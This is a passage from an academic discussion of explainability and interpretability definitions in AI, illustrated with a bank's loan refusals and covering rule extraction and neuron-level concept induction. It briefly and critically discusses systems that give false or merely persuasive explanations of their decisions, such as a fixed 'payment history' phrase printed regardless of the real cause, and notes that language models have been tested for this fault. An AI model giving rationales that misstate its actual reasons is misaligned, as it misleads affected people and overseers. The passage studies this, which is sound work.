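The evidence for these findings is uneven. Miller and his sources draw on more than 250 publications, but most of that research concerns how people explain human behaviour and everyday events, and he relies on the argument that people will expect the same from machines. User studies by Lim and Dey provide some support, since participants often asked software "why not ...?" questions. In an eye-tracking experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues, people judging whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate looked along the path the second ball would have taken without the collision. This is good evidence that people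 imagine the absence of a cause, but Miller distinguishes that from imagining a different outcome, or foil. Van Bouwel and Weber reject the claim that every why-question has a foil. They think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want an unbroken chain of causes. Miller's statement that people request only contrastive explanations is therefore too strong, though it is probably right for a disappointed applicant.

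### Good reasons and actual reasons

An applicant who asks why the bank refused them may want to know what caused the refusal or what justifies it. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes two senses of "why", "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them that way. For the refusal, the "how come?" answer is that the missed payments brought the score below 0, and the "what for?" answer is that the bank sets a threshold to avoid losses. The second answer is close to a justification, and it would be just as good if the bank had used a neural network that ignored missed payments.

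Lawyers relate explanation and justification differently. In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a justification gives the main factors behind a decision and the reasons it is right and just, so every justification includes an explanation. The bank would then have to say how it reached its refusal in order to justify it, which Miller does not require.

A justification in Miller's sense can still be useful. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, generated plain-language justifications for people with no training in machine learning, drawing on knowledge of the subject rather than of the model. In their experiment, these significantly helped people decide correctly whether a prediction was accurate. The users needed evidence about the prediction, which they could get without learning how the model worked. But it is dangerous to present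 such a justification as the model's actual reasoning. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, note that critics already dismiss post hoc explanations of black boxes as rationalisations.

Miller accepts persuasion more readily than Lipton does. He suggests that if the aim is to make people trust a system, it may sometimes be better to give a less likely explanation that convinces them than to convey the true cause. This fits his account of explanation as a social process, in which the explainer and the listener may have different goals, but it fits badly with his definition of interpretability. An applicant who accepts a convincing but false cause may trust the system more, but has not understood the cause of the decision, so by Miller's definition the decision is no more interpretable than before.

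### Understanding by whom, of what, and how much

Because Miller's definition refers to an observer, nobody can tell from the model alone how interpretable its decisions are. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) adopts his definition and infers that one model is more interpretable than another if its decisions are easier to understand. That comparison is valid only for the same observer. A statistician may find the bank's logistic regression easier to follow than a long list of if-then rules, while a loan officer may find the rules easier.

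Miller gives no scale for the degree of understanding. Barbiero and colleagues offer a possible one. They call a function completely interpretable to a user if the user's own reasoning, suitably translated, gives the same result as the function for every input, and partially interpretable if it does so for only some inputs. Their definition makes the observer explicit, but it measures whether people can predict results. Someone could learn from experience to predict refusals without knowing their cause.

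The cause is also hard to identify. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* argues that when a few equations determine everything a scientific model does, those equations are the true causes of its output, and the observer need not follow each operation. It notes that even the best experts cannot predict most results of modern scientific models without a computer, so simulatability should not be required of them. On this view, the formula caused the loan refusal, whereas by Halpern and Pearl's definition the cause is the missed payments, the income or the years in the job. An applicant may understand that their missed payments counted against them without knowing the formula. The professionals at JPMorgan Chase had the weights of small models but could not judge what a change in an input would do.

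Although Miller treats interpretability and explainability as one, he can still express most of the distinctions other authors draw, in different terms. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), explainability is explanation for ordinary people and interpretability is explanation for theorists. Miller can express this by naming the observer. Leblanc measures interpretability by what a given person can understand from the model without a separate explanation. Miller can express that too, because he treats explanation and inherently clear decisions as different routes to understanding.

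*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) is harder to accommodate. It defines explainability as how well a system can clarify the causes of its outputs, and interpretability as how much an agent gains from that clarification and can use. If the bank's system writes an accurate letter full of statistical terms, its explainability is the same for every reader, but its interpretability is higher for a statistician than for most applicants. Miller can call the letter an explanation and the two readers different observers, but he has no separate term for the system's ability to write it.

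Miller loosely describes explainable AI as an agent that reveals the causes of its own or another agent's decisions. The bank's formula, printed on a sheet of paper, is highly interpretable to anyone comfortable with arithmetic, and because Miller equates interpretability with explainability, it is also highly explainable. But it is not an agent and reveals nothing unless somebody works through it, so it is not explainable AI in the sense that most of his article discusses.

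## What do Doran, Schulz and Besold mean by opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems?

In 2017 Derek Doran, Sarah Schulz and Tarek Besold answered Lipton's call for definitions with a short position paper for a workshop on comprehensibility and explanation in AI. They sort AI systems by what a user can learn about how the system turns input into output. They describe opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems, and close with a fourth kind, the truly explainable system, which produces its own line of reasoning. The paper contains no data apart from some word counts, so its value depends on whether its definitions are useful for sorting systems.

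Lipton had listed properties of models, whereas Doran and colleagues classify systems by how they appear to a user. Two banks could therefore use the same model but have systems in different classes, because one shows its customers more.

### Opaque systems

The user of an opaque system cannot see the mechanism that maps inputs to outputs. Doran and colleagues compare such a system to an oracle, which makes predictions without indicating how or why. One of their examples is licensed closed-source software whose vendor will not reveal how it works. Another is the "genuine" black box, where even inspecting the algorithm or code gives no insight into how the system reasons.

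If the bank's system prints only "refused", it is opaque to the applicant. This is true whether the large neural network or the four-parameter formula made the decision, because the applicant sees neither.

The word "opaque" therefore covers very different obstacles. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, had separated them a year earlier in an analysis of spam filters, search engines, credit scoring and similar systems. Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity:

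- Secrecy. A company or a state hides how the system works, to protect itself and possibly to deceive.
- Technical illiteracy. Reading and writing code is a specialist skill, and most people lack it.
- Complexity and scale. Machine-learning algorithms optimise over a great many dimensions at once, which does not match the way people reason.

Each of these needs a different remedy. If the bank is hiding the formula, the bank can publish it. An applicant who still cannot read the formula needs some training or someone to explain it. Publishing and training would not help much with the neural network, because its weights would mean little even to a trained reader.

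Doran and colleagues could reply that they are describing the user's position, and that an applicant who receives a one-word answer is equally ignorant whatever makes the system opaque. This is a fair defence, but it limits the definition's usefulness, because a regulator who learns only that a system is opaque does not know whether to demand disclosure or a different model.

A year later, Besold and Uckelman repeated the distinction between the three kinds of system and also described Burrell's sources of opacity. They think that systems able to explain their decisions would help with opacity caused by illiteracy and complexity, but that secrecy may be hard to overcome and people may not always want to overcome it. Still, a bank can usefully tell applicants that missed payments counted against them without publishing the weights.

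Besold and Uckelman also quote Burrell's observation that people who receive a decision may not know what the inputs were. The three definitions don't cover this problem, because they concern only the path from input to output. Suppose the refused applicant has never missed a payment, but the bank's records are wrong. An applicant who knows the whole formula will calculate a score of 0.4, conclude that the bank should have approved the loan, and still not understand why it refused.

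### Interpretable systems

A user of an interpretable system can see, study and understand how the system mathematically maps inputs to outputs. This requires the user to know enough to follow the mapping. Doran and colleagues take most of their examples from standard statistics and machine learning: regression, support vector machines, decision trees, analysis of variance and clustering.

Doran, Schulz and Besold write that a user can compare the weights in a regression to see the relative importance of each input. This comparison can mislead, because each weight depends on the units of its input. In the loan formula, the weight on a missed payment (0.8, ignoring the sign) is sixteen times the weight on income (0.05), but only because the bank records income in thousands. If it recorded income in hundreds of thousands, the weight would be 5, and income would seem to matter about six times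 as much as missed payments, although every decision would stay the same. A statistician knows to put the inputs on a common scale before comparing their weights, but most applicants don't.

A support vector machine separates two groups of past cases with a boundary and classifies a new case by the side it falls on. Doran and colleagues call these machines interpretable insofar as the classes depend on where a case lies relative to the boundary. The loan formula also has a boundary, made up of all possible applicants who score exactly 0. But many support vector machines compare cases using a function called a kernel, which allows the boundary to curve. When it does, there may be no single weight for missed payments. Doran and colleagues require an interpretable kernel for clustering but do not state the same condition for support vector machines, which need it just as much.

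The definition mentions a user, so the same model can fall into different classes for different users. The bank's model is interpretable to a statistician who reads its published formula, but not to an applicant who cannot follow an exponential function. The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) makes the similar point that formal interpretations may explain nothing to people unfamiliar with formal computational systems.

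The definition is defensible if "interpretable" describes a relation between a system and a person. A novel in Hungarian is readable to some people and not to others, but "readable" is still a useful word. Doran and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they write that deep neural networks are unlikely to be interpretable "by most users". But then their list of interpretable models is incomplete, because it doesn't specify who can interpret them.

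Besold and Uckelman amend the definition so that a system is interpretable if a user can understand the mapping given whatever expertise, resources or tools this may require. Whether a system counts as interpretable then depends less on who is looking at it, but it is no longer clear what the definition excludes, since a neural network might qualify if the tools were good enough. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) follows Burrell in tying opacity to users as well as systems. It calls a system opaque in practice when its users lack the skills to examine it, and opaque in principle when nobody, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. On this account, the published loan formula is opaque only in practice, and only to some applicants.

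How far tools can make a network interpretable is partly an empirical question. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies Doran and colleagues' scheme to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. In one case, OpenAI researchers traced how neurons in the first five convolutional layers of an image-recognition network combine to detect curves. They then reproduced the mechanism by setting the weights of a blank network by hand, and the handmade curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. Rabiza argues that such work lets technically proficient people analyse the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, and so fits what Doran and colleagues require of an interpretable system.

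The rebuilt circuit is good evidence that the researchers understood that part of the network. But Doran and colleagues describe degrees of comprehensibility and not of interpretability, so a network that specialists understand only in part has no obvious place in their scheme. This omission matters because many authors agree that some black boxes are more open to interpretation than others, as Ciatto and colleagues (2025) report in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*.

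*Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Medicine* proposes the labels transparent, translucent and opaque for medical products used around surgery. Under this scheme, a product is opaque if it has so many parameters that a person can interpret it only with an external tool. The network with the curve detectors could therefore be opaque in this sense but interpretable to a specialist in Besold and Uckelman's sense.

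### Comprehensible systems

A comprehensible system emits symbols along with its output, and these let the user relate properties of the input to the output. The symbols are usually words but can also be visualisations. Doran and colleagues connect the idea with criteria for machine learning that Donald Michie set out in 1988. In their example, a system emits the names of objects for a photograph. A user would notice that the objects appear in the picture and are often found in factories.

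The user, not the system, connects the symbols to the input and output, using background knowledge that may be only an intuition about how they belong together. Doran and colleagues therefore regard comprehensibility as a matter of degree. The more easily a user can put the symbols together and make sense of them, the more comprehensible the system is.

The bank could have its neural network print "refused: payment history". An applicant can use this phrase to connect their missed payments to the refusal, so the system is comprehensible, although its mechanism remains hidden. It would be more comprehensible if it printed "two missed payments in the past year", and less so if it printed "R07", a code that a loan officer might know but an applicant would have to look up.

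Users also differ in how much they demand. According to Doran and colleagues, some accept arbitrary relationships between the symbols, while others are satisfied only under tightly constrained assumptions. This is a problem for a definition based on ease, because the least critical users would find systems the most comprehensible. For example, an applicant might take "payment history" to mean a late rent payment that the bank doesn't know about. They would have made sense of the symbol easily but misunderstood the decision.

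The paper's examples of comprehensible models fit the definition badly. One is t-SNE, a method for drawing a flat map of cases that each have many measurements, so that similar cases tend to lie close together. A bank could use it to plot its past borrowers, and might notice a cluster of people who defaulted. But t-SNE only displays data, and produces no separate output, such as a loan decision, for the map to accompany.

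The example would work if the map were attached to a system that makes decisions. If the network printed "refused" next to a map of past borrowers, with the applicant's dot in the middle of the defaulters, the map would count as a symbol in the paper's sense. One might also argue that people do not always want to know about the model itself. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) points out that they may be looking for structures in the input data that the model uses and that people cannot immediately see. The map is useful for that purpose, but an analyst who finds the cluster has learned something about borrowers and may still not know why the bank refused this applicant.

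The other example is a set of pictures showing what parts of an image-recognition network respond to. These pictures concern a model, but they reveal part of its mechanism, and a system is interpretable when its mechanism is visible. The researchers who traced the curve detectors relied on such pictures, and Rabiza counts their work towards interpretability. He adds that knowing a system's mechanism does not necessarily make the system more comprehensible. Researchers can have a language model write short descriptions of a network's components, but readers need background knowledge to understand them, and some components respond to patterns too subtle or abstract for people to grasp.

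A more serious weakness is that the definition doesn't require the symbols to reflect the computation. Suppose the bank's programmers make the system print "payment history" on every refusal. The applicant can still relate the phrase to two missed payments and to the outcome, even if the network refused them because of their income. The system would seem to qualify as comprehensible even though its symbols were false. Researchers have since tested language models for a similar fault.

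A charitable reader could take the definition to require that symbols let the user relate input to output correctly, which false symbols do not. Besold and Uckelman offer a better reply without changing the definition. They still allow a comprehensible system to be a "communicating black box", but they require any explanation it gives to be sufficiently accurate and truthful. The bank's fixed phrase may therefore come from a comprehensible system, but it fails as an explanation if missed payments played no part in the decision. Besold and Uckelman leave open how much truth is enough, so they don't settle whether the phrase would be adequate if missed payments counted a little and income a great deal.

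*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*, a systematic review, counts symbols such as highlights, boxes and text markers as "proxy explainability" if they accompany an individual prediction, even when they do not come from a method for tracing the prediction to its causes in the model. This closely follows the wording of the 2017 definition. A box around a tooth helps a dentist see where to look but does not show what led the model to its prediction.

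### Two ways out of opacity

Doran and colleagues regard interpretable and comprehensible systems as improvements on opaque ones, and as separate from each other. An interpretable system must have a visible mechanism, while a comprehensible one need only give users symbols they can reason about, so its mechanism may be hidden. The published regression is interpretable to anyone who can follow it, but if it returns only a probability, it gives other applicants nothing to reason about. The network that adds "payment history" gives them a symbol they can reason about but hides its mechanism. A system can also be both interpretable and comprehensible, as when a bank publishes its formula and sends a letter that applies it to the applicant.

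| | Decision only | Decision with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism hidden | The bank says "refused": opaque | A neural network adds "payment history": comprehensible |
| Mechanism visible, and the user understands it | The bank publishes the regression: interpretable | The bank publishes the regression and adds "missed payments lowered your score by 1.6": interpretable and comprehensible |

The paper uses "opaque" in two senses, which can be confusing. As the name of a class, it refers to systems that give the user only an output. But when Doran and colleagues write that a comprehensible system "can be opaque", they mean only that its mechanism is hidden.

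Doran, Schulz and Besold want researchers to work on both interpretable and comprehensible systems because different users need different things. They give the example of a doctor, whom they suggest most people see as a kind of black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. When talking to a patient, the doctor mentions high-level indicators from the tests without explaining how the tests work, so to the patient the doctor should be like a comprehensible system. When talking to colleagues, the doctor can outline the technical reasoning from the symptoms and results to the diagnosis. The colleagues can check that the doctor has weighed the evidence reasonably, much as an analyst checks a model, so to them the doctor may be like an interpretable system.

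The doctor example is persuasive about audiences but less convincing as an example of interpretability, because colleagues cannot inspect the process that produced the diagnosis. They hear only the doctor's account of it, which, as Lipton warned, may not match the process. They can check whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, but that is closer to checking a justification than to inspecting the process. An analyst with the bank's formula can inspect the process, because the formula is the calculation that led to the refusal.

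### Trust, fairness and completeness

Doran and colleagues also discuss traits that people expect of explainable systems: confidence, trust, safety, ethicality and fairness. They report that some authors would not call a system explainable without these traits. Doran and colleagues treat the traits as external because they depend on the user as well as the model. Confidence in an interpretable system depends on whether the user can understand its mapping. Trust depends partly on a person's bias for or against AI and past experience with it. They argue that a user can evaluate safety, ethicality and fairness only by understanding society's standards and reasoning about the system's symbols or mathematics. They consider it fortunate that the systems of the time left this evaluation to people, who could stop an unfair recommendation before anyone acted on it.

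This groups together traits that depend on the user in different ways. An applicant's trust depends on the applicant, but an auditor can establish whether the bank refuses one group far more often than another with the same repayment record by counting refusals, without understanding the model. Judging whether the difference is unfair requires social standards. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, likewise point out that a system can be fair, private or robust without being explainable, and that an explanation cannot guarantee these properties. The human safeguard also requires a person with the time and authority to overrule the system, and a bank that automates its refusals may not have one.

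Completeness is not among the traits, and Doran and colleagues doubt that it is always desirable. An incomplete explanation, in their sense, has parts missing, rather than covering everything in less detail. A doctor, for example, may build on a patient's incomplete and slightly inaccurate ideas about an illness, or leave out worrying details that make no difference to the treatment. John Zerilli, of the University of Oxford, similarly argues that deep networks are so hard to understand that researchers have had to put interpretable explanations ahead of complete and even realistic ones. He considers this approach broadly right.

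Whether an omission is harmful depends on what the listener wants to do. "Payment history" may be enough for an applicant who suspects a mistake in the bank's records. But for an applicant who hopes to get the loan next year, it omits perhaps the most useful fact, that an income of 64 thousand would have been enough despite the missed payments. The comparison with a doctor also assumes that the explainer is on the listener's side. A doctor leaves things out to spare the patient, while a bank may prefer to leave out whatever could lead to a complaint.

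### How later authors changed the scheme

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) do not rank interpretable and comprehensible systems, but some later authors do. Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the three definitions but describe comprehensible systems as going "beyond mere interpretation". This would rank the network that prints "payment history" above the published regression, although the network's users know nothing about how it works.

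In *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), who study teams of people and robots, deliberately treat the three classes as successive levels. Contrary to Doran and colleagues, they hold that understanding implies interpretation. A system that discloses nothing is incomprehensible. It becomes interpretable when it discloses such things as its goals and decisions, and understandable when it also clarifies how they are related. In their example, a rescue robot is interpretable if it tells its human partner that they should search the kitchen, and understandable if it adds that its sensors show two trapped people there.

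This ordering suits a robot that keeps announcing its plans, but it sets a much lower standard for "interpretable", since the human partner has seen none of the robot's mathematics. By Doran and colleagues' definitions, the robot that only announces the search would still be opaque, and the one that gives a reason would be comprehensible.

Markus and colleagues reject the distinction between interpretable and comprehensible systems as unnecessary in practice. They argue that lack of access to a model's inner workings limits how accurately an explanation can describe the model, so their measure of that accuracy, fidelity, already accounts for the difference. This is reasonable for a developer choosing between methods, who has access to the model anyway, but it works less well for the applicant. A bank could keep its formula secret and still report exactly how much each input contributed to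 the score. The report would have high fidelity, but the applicant could check it only if they had the formula to apply to their own record.

Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid (2020), in *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support*, give "comprehensible" a wider meaning, using "comprehensible artificial intelligence" as an umbrella term for interpretable, explainable and interactive machine learning. Within it they separate transparency, which matters especially to experts who want to explore what a model has learned, from comprehensibility, which matters to the people a decision affects. This is much the same as the division between the doctor's colleagues and the patient.

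Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024), in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*, also use "comprehensible" for a parent category, which includes both models that people can follow by default and methods that explain a black box afterwards. It excludes reasoning that rationalises a decision independently of how the model made it. By this definition, the bank's published regression is comprehensible, but the fixed phrase it prints on every refusal is not a comprehensible method. By the wording of the 2017 definition, the regression on its own is interpretable but not comprehensible, while the system with the fixed phrase counts as comprehensible.

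## What would make a system truly explainable, according to Doran, Schulz and Besold?

When a bank publishes its loan formula, or its network prints "payment history" next to a refusal, the applicant still has to turn this material into an explanation. Doran and colleagues end their 2017 paper with a fourth kind of system, which they call truly explainable and which would produce the explanation itself. They spend about a page on the idea and do not build such a system. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

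1. An explanation of a decision needs a line of reasoning that leads to the decision, stated in features of the input that people understand.
2. An interpretable system shows users its mathematics and a comprehensible system gives them symbols, but both leave the reasoning to the user.
3. Users who know different things about the data and the subject will reason their way to different explanations of the same decision.
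4. Interpretable and comprehensible systems therefore enable explanations without giving any, and it can be dangerous to leave the rest to users.

The argument is stronger against comprehensible systems than against interpretable ones. The words "payment history" leave most of the reasoning to the applicant, but the bank's formula is already close to a line of reasoning in familiar terms. If the bank printed the applicant's calculation in its letter, the applicant would have little left to work out. A regression with thousands of inputs is different, because someone has to decide which inputs to mention.

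Differences between users' explanations are dangerous only when some of the explanations are false, or when somebody acts on one that does not suit their purpose. Someone who misreads "payment history" may be wrong about the refusal, but people can also reach different explanations that are all correct, as when one applicant blames the missed payments and another blames the income.

### Do rules show how but not why?

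Some models, such as decision trees, already produce rules that people can read. A tree trained on the bank's records might contain the rule "refuse if there are two or more missed payments and the income is below 50 thousand". Doran and colleagues do not consider such a rule an explanation, because rules "merely shed light into how, not why, decisions are made".

This complaint is only partly fair, because an applicant can ask why they were refused or why the bank has the rule. If the tree made the decision, the rule answers the first question well. It names two facts about the applicant and shows that this rule would not have applied if either had been different. But it does not explain why the bank refuses people like that, so the complaint is fair there. Clancey met the same problem in MYCIN, whose rules were correct but gave students no reason to believe them. In the 1970s he and his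 colleagues thought that explaining a rule meant supplying the causal and social context that justifies it. By 1993 he called such descriptions post hoc design rationales. They do not prove a rule correct, but they help later readers see why somebody wrote it and how to improve it.

A rule that a program has learned doesn't even have a design rationale, since nobody wrote it. The training procedure kept the rule because it separated past borrowers who repaid from those who did not. An economist could add that people with low incomes and missed payments have little to fall back on. This may be a good reason to trust the rule, but the training procedure did not use it to arrive at the rule.

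### A reasoning engine for the loan network

Doran and colleagues propose adding a knowledge base and a reasoning engine to a comprehensible system. The knowledge base records how the concepts in a field are related, and the reasoning engine is a program that makes logical deductions. The network outputs its decision along with some symbols. The engine then looks up the symbols in the knowledge base and uses the relationships it finds to deduce how the symbols are connected to the decision.

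Suppose the bank's network prints "refused", "two missed payments" and "income 40 thousand". The bank's staff have written a knowledge base with three rules:

- Record rule: anyone who has missed two or more payments has a poor payment record.
- Risk rule: anyone with a poor payment record and an income below 50 thousand is likely to default.
- Policy rule: the bank refuses anyone who is likely to default.

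The engine applies the record rule to the two missed payments and concludes that the applicant has a poor payment record. It then applies the risk rule to this record and the applicant's income, and concludes that the applicant is likely to default. The policy rule then leads to the refusal. The bank can put these steps into a letter, and every applicant in this position will receive the same argument, however they would have interpreted "payment history" on their own.

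Nothing in this deduction depends on how the network reached its decision. Even if the symbols are accurate and the network did rely on missed payments and income, the bank's staff supplied the rules that connect them to the refusal. The letter may be a good justification without describing what the network did. Doran and colleagues ask for a line of reasoning that explains the model's own decision-making process, but their design does not guarantee one. Besold and Uckelman note a year later that many people are good at rationalising their decisions afterwards, and that we generally do not count these rationalisations as adequate explanations. The same doubt applies to the reasoning that a language model writes out.

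An auditor could catch some failures by comparing the engine's conclusions with the network's decisions. If the refused applicant had spent twenty years in the job instead of four, the bank's original formula would give a score of 0.4 and approve the loan. A network that behaves like the formula would also approve it, but the three rules would still lead to a refusal. The rules also do not cover every applicant. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a set of rules as exhaustive if it allows at most one output for every input. The bank's rules are not exhaustive, because a network could approve or refuse someone with one missed payment without breaking any of them.

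### Taking the rules from the network

The rules could instead come from the network rather than the staff. Doran and colleagues point to neural-symbolic integration, a field that combines neural networks with logic, and in particular to methods that extract symbolic rules from trained networks. They write only that this work, together with research on what people find comprehensible, "might pave the way" to systems that explain themselves.

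An early system of this kind was TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented in the mid-1990s. TREPAN builds a decision tree that imitates a network. It does not examine the weights. It makes up cases, asks the network to classify them and chooses the tree's questions accordingly. To decide which branch to extend next, it calculates a value for the node n at the end of each branch:

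f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated fraction of cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the estimated fraction of those on which the tree agrees with the network. If 40% of loan applicants reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them, the value is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If 10% reach another node and the tree agrees on half of them, the value is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN extends that branch first.

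Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, with at most 15 questions in each tree. On new cases, the trees gave the same answer as the network 94.1% of the time for heart disease, 95.9% for votes in Congress, and 92.4% and 85.7% for two DNA tasks. The trees were also more accurate than trees trained directly on the data. For heart disease, the network was right in 84.5% of cases, the TREPAN tree in 81.8%, and a tree from a standard algorithm in 71.0%.

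These are good results for imitation, but at 85.7% fidelity the tree explains a decision the network did not make in about one case in seven. Even full agreement on the answers would not establish that the tree is faithful to the network's process, because two programs can refuse the same applicants by different calculations. TREPAN does have one advantage over a simple comparison on past records, because it draws the value of each input separately when it makes up cases. This helps to tell apart inputs that usually go together, such as income and time in a job. Besold and Uckelman nevertheless class tree extraction among methods that illustrate a system's behaviour but leave out the details of its algorithm, and they see possible problems where legal liability is at stake.

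A recent system shows that rules can be trained to imitate a network and still fail to explain it. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, used an evolutionary algorithm to breed sets of if-then rules that match a network's outputs, and rewarded short sets as well as accurate ones. In one experiment they trained a network on the middle 80% of a data set about breast masses and tested it on the remaining, more extreme cases. The network classified 75.9% of these correctly, while the short rule sets, which averaged 1.5 conditions each, classified 92.5% correctly. Kodavanti and colleagues reasonably count this as a success, since the rules generalise better. But the rules must have disagreed with the network on at least 16% of the cases. A hospital might prefer to use the rules, but it should not offer them as an explanation of what the network does with unusual patients.

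Extracted rules can also be too long to read, and a knowledge base can help shorten them. Sarker, Xie, Doran and colleagues (2017) explain how in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*. To apply their reasoning to the bank, suppose a network's behaviour amounts to two rules, one refusing people with a low income and a missed card payment, the other refusing people with a low income and a missed mortgage payment. If the knowledge base records both as missed debt payments, a single rule about low incomes and missed debt payments can replace the two. The shorter rule may be less accurate, because it also covers missed car payments, which may not affect the network's decisions.

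In their first test, Sarker and colleagues used three photographs of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones, each with a list of the objects in it. They linked the objects to an ontology (a structured vocabulary) of about 25,000 terms. A program then searched for logical descriptions that fit the outdoor pictures but not the indoor ones. It returned ten, including "contains a window", "contains a transitway" and "contains no ceiling". The researchers assumed that a network had sorted the pictures, rather than running one, and took the object lists from the data set, so the test could not show which of the ten descriptions, if any, matched a network's reasons. In another test, the program described mountain scenes as pictures that contain a body of water, because all four examples happened to show a river or a lake.

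Another of their results is directly relevant to the 2017 argument. The program had to distinguish eight warehouse scenes from four workrooms. It described the warehouses by what they lacked, and had to mention industrial supplies as well as furniture because the ontology did not classify a shelf as furniture.

The program might have given a different explanation with a different ontology. Explanations that use a knowledge base are therefore still influenced by background knowledge, but it comes from whoever wrote the ontology instead of from each user. Good domain knowledge can still make the result easier to follow. Confalonieri, Moscoso del Prado and colleagues (2019), including Besold, added ontologies to TREPAN in *An Ontology-based Approach to Explaining Artificial Neural Networks*, and people in their study found the resulting trees more understandable.

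### Looking inside

Researchers have since applied the same kind of search inside real networks. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene and examined 64 neurons in one of its late layers. For each neuron, they collected pictures that activated it strongly and pictures that hardly activated it, then used a program to find a concept that separated the two groups. They labelled the neuron with that concept and searched the web for new pictures of it. They confirmed the label if at least 80% of the new pictures activated the neuron, which happened for 32 of the 64. In a further test, pictures of the labelled concept activated 29 of these 32 neurons significantly more strongly than pictures of other concepts did.

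Some labels fit much better than others. The "crosswalk" neuron had a median activation of 3.20 for crosswalks and 0 for other pictures, whereas the "fence" neuron had 3.07 for fences and 1.61 for other pictures. In a newer study of farm images, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) tested 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a visual property and confirmed 27.4% of them. The confirmation rate averaged 40.2% in the middle layers but 12.0% in the deep layers, which are closer to the decision. This may be partly because the study used properties such as edges and textures, while deeper neurons tend to respond to more complex patterns.

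A label saying that a neuron responds to crosswalks does not explain how the network reasons from crosswalks to "street". Other methods supply that step by turning parts of a network into conditions of a rule. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one such method, NeSyFOLD, which produces rules such as "a picture shows a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow and no sink". The rules form a new model that makes the decisions, and a program can print an exact justification for each decision.

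Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, come closest to the reasoning engine that Doran, Schulz and Besold proposed in 2017. They use a second network to break a language model's internal activity into features, many of which match concepts people recognise. An engine treats the active features as true statements and applies rules to them until no new conclusions follow. It then changes the model's internal activity to steer the answer towards the conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, answered 50.3% of five-step logic puzzles correctly on its own and 95.3% with the engine.

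The engine's deduction is now one of the causes of the answer, so the main objection is much weaker. But Helff and colleagues gave the engine the rules of each puzzle, and the engine did the deducing. Its steps help explain the combined system, though they reveal little about how Llama reasons by itself. If the bank installed such an engine in its network, the letter about poor payment records could become true, because the bank would have changed how it decides. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) takes a related approach, using networks designed so that a logical formula can describe them exactly, and argues that rules extracted after training never match the network exactly. Neither approach explains a refusal that an ordinary network has already issued.

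### Why is that car red?

So far, the question has been whether an explanation describes the network. Besold and Uckelman also ask what it does for the person who wanted it. They reject the view, which they find in the philosopher Robert Nozick, that explanation is a relation between things in the world that holds whether or not anybody knows about it. In their example, someone asks why a car is red. Several answers may be true, but each suits a different situation:

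| Answer | Situation in which it could explain |
|---|---|
| It reflects light with wavelengths of about 625 to 740 nanometres | A physics class is watching cars go by |
| Someone painted it red | Police looking for a blue car find that the car with the right number plate is red |
| No one painted it blue | A workshop has an order to turn red cars blue |
| Red is the owner's favourite colour | A dealer is selling a red version of a model that is usually blue |
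| The dealer had only red cars | Friends are discussing an owner who usually prefers other colours |

Besold and Uckelman set three conditions for a reason to count as a practical explanation. It must be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. For an applicant who hopes to reapply, "an income of 64 thousand would have been enough" meets all three if the bank uses the formula. An explanation that cites the wavelength of red light would fail the second condition for somebody who has never heard of wavelengths.

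Doran, Schulz and Besold relax the demand for truth because false theories can explain a good deal. During the twentieth century, physicists replaced one model of the atom after another, and each had more explanatory power than the last. To show that there are limits, they discuss the belief that thunder is a god banging a hammer. This may answer a listener's question and even suggest what to do, such as offering a sacrifice, but it is far from the truth. They conclude only that it is not a very good explanation, although by their own third condition it should not count as an explanation at all. It is therefore unclear whether truth is a requirement for an explanation or a measure of its quality.

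For AI systems they turn these ideas into four requirements:

- Communicative effectiveness: users understand the explanation and its consequences well enough to adapt how they deal with the system.
- Sufficient accuracy: the explanation is accurate enough for the system, the user and the context, and may give up some accuracy to be easier to understand.
- Sufficient truthfulness: it is true enough, though a simplification or an omission may be acceptable.
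- Epistemic satisfaction: users feel that their search for an explanation has succeeded.

Each is necessary, and together they are meant to be sufficient. These descriptions make it hard to distinguish accuracy from truthfulness, but the list still shows the fault in the reasoning engine. A letter based on the staff's three rules might be clear, useful and satisfying, but if the network refused the applicant for some other reason, the letter would not be accurate or truthful enough.

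### Satisfaction and private knowledge

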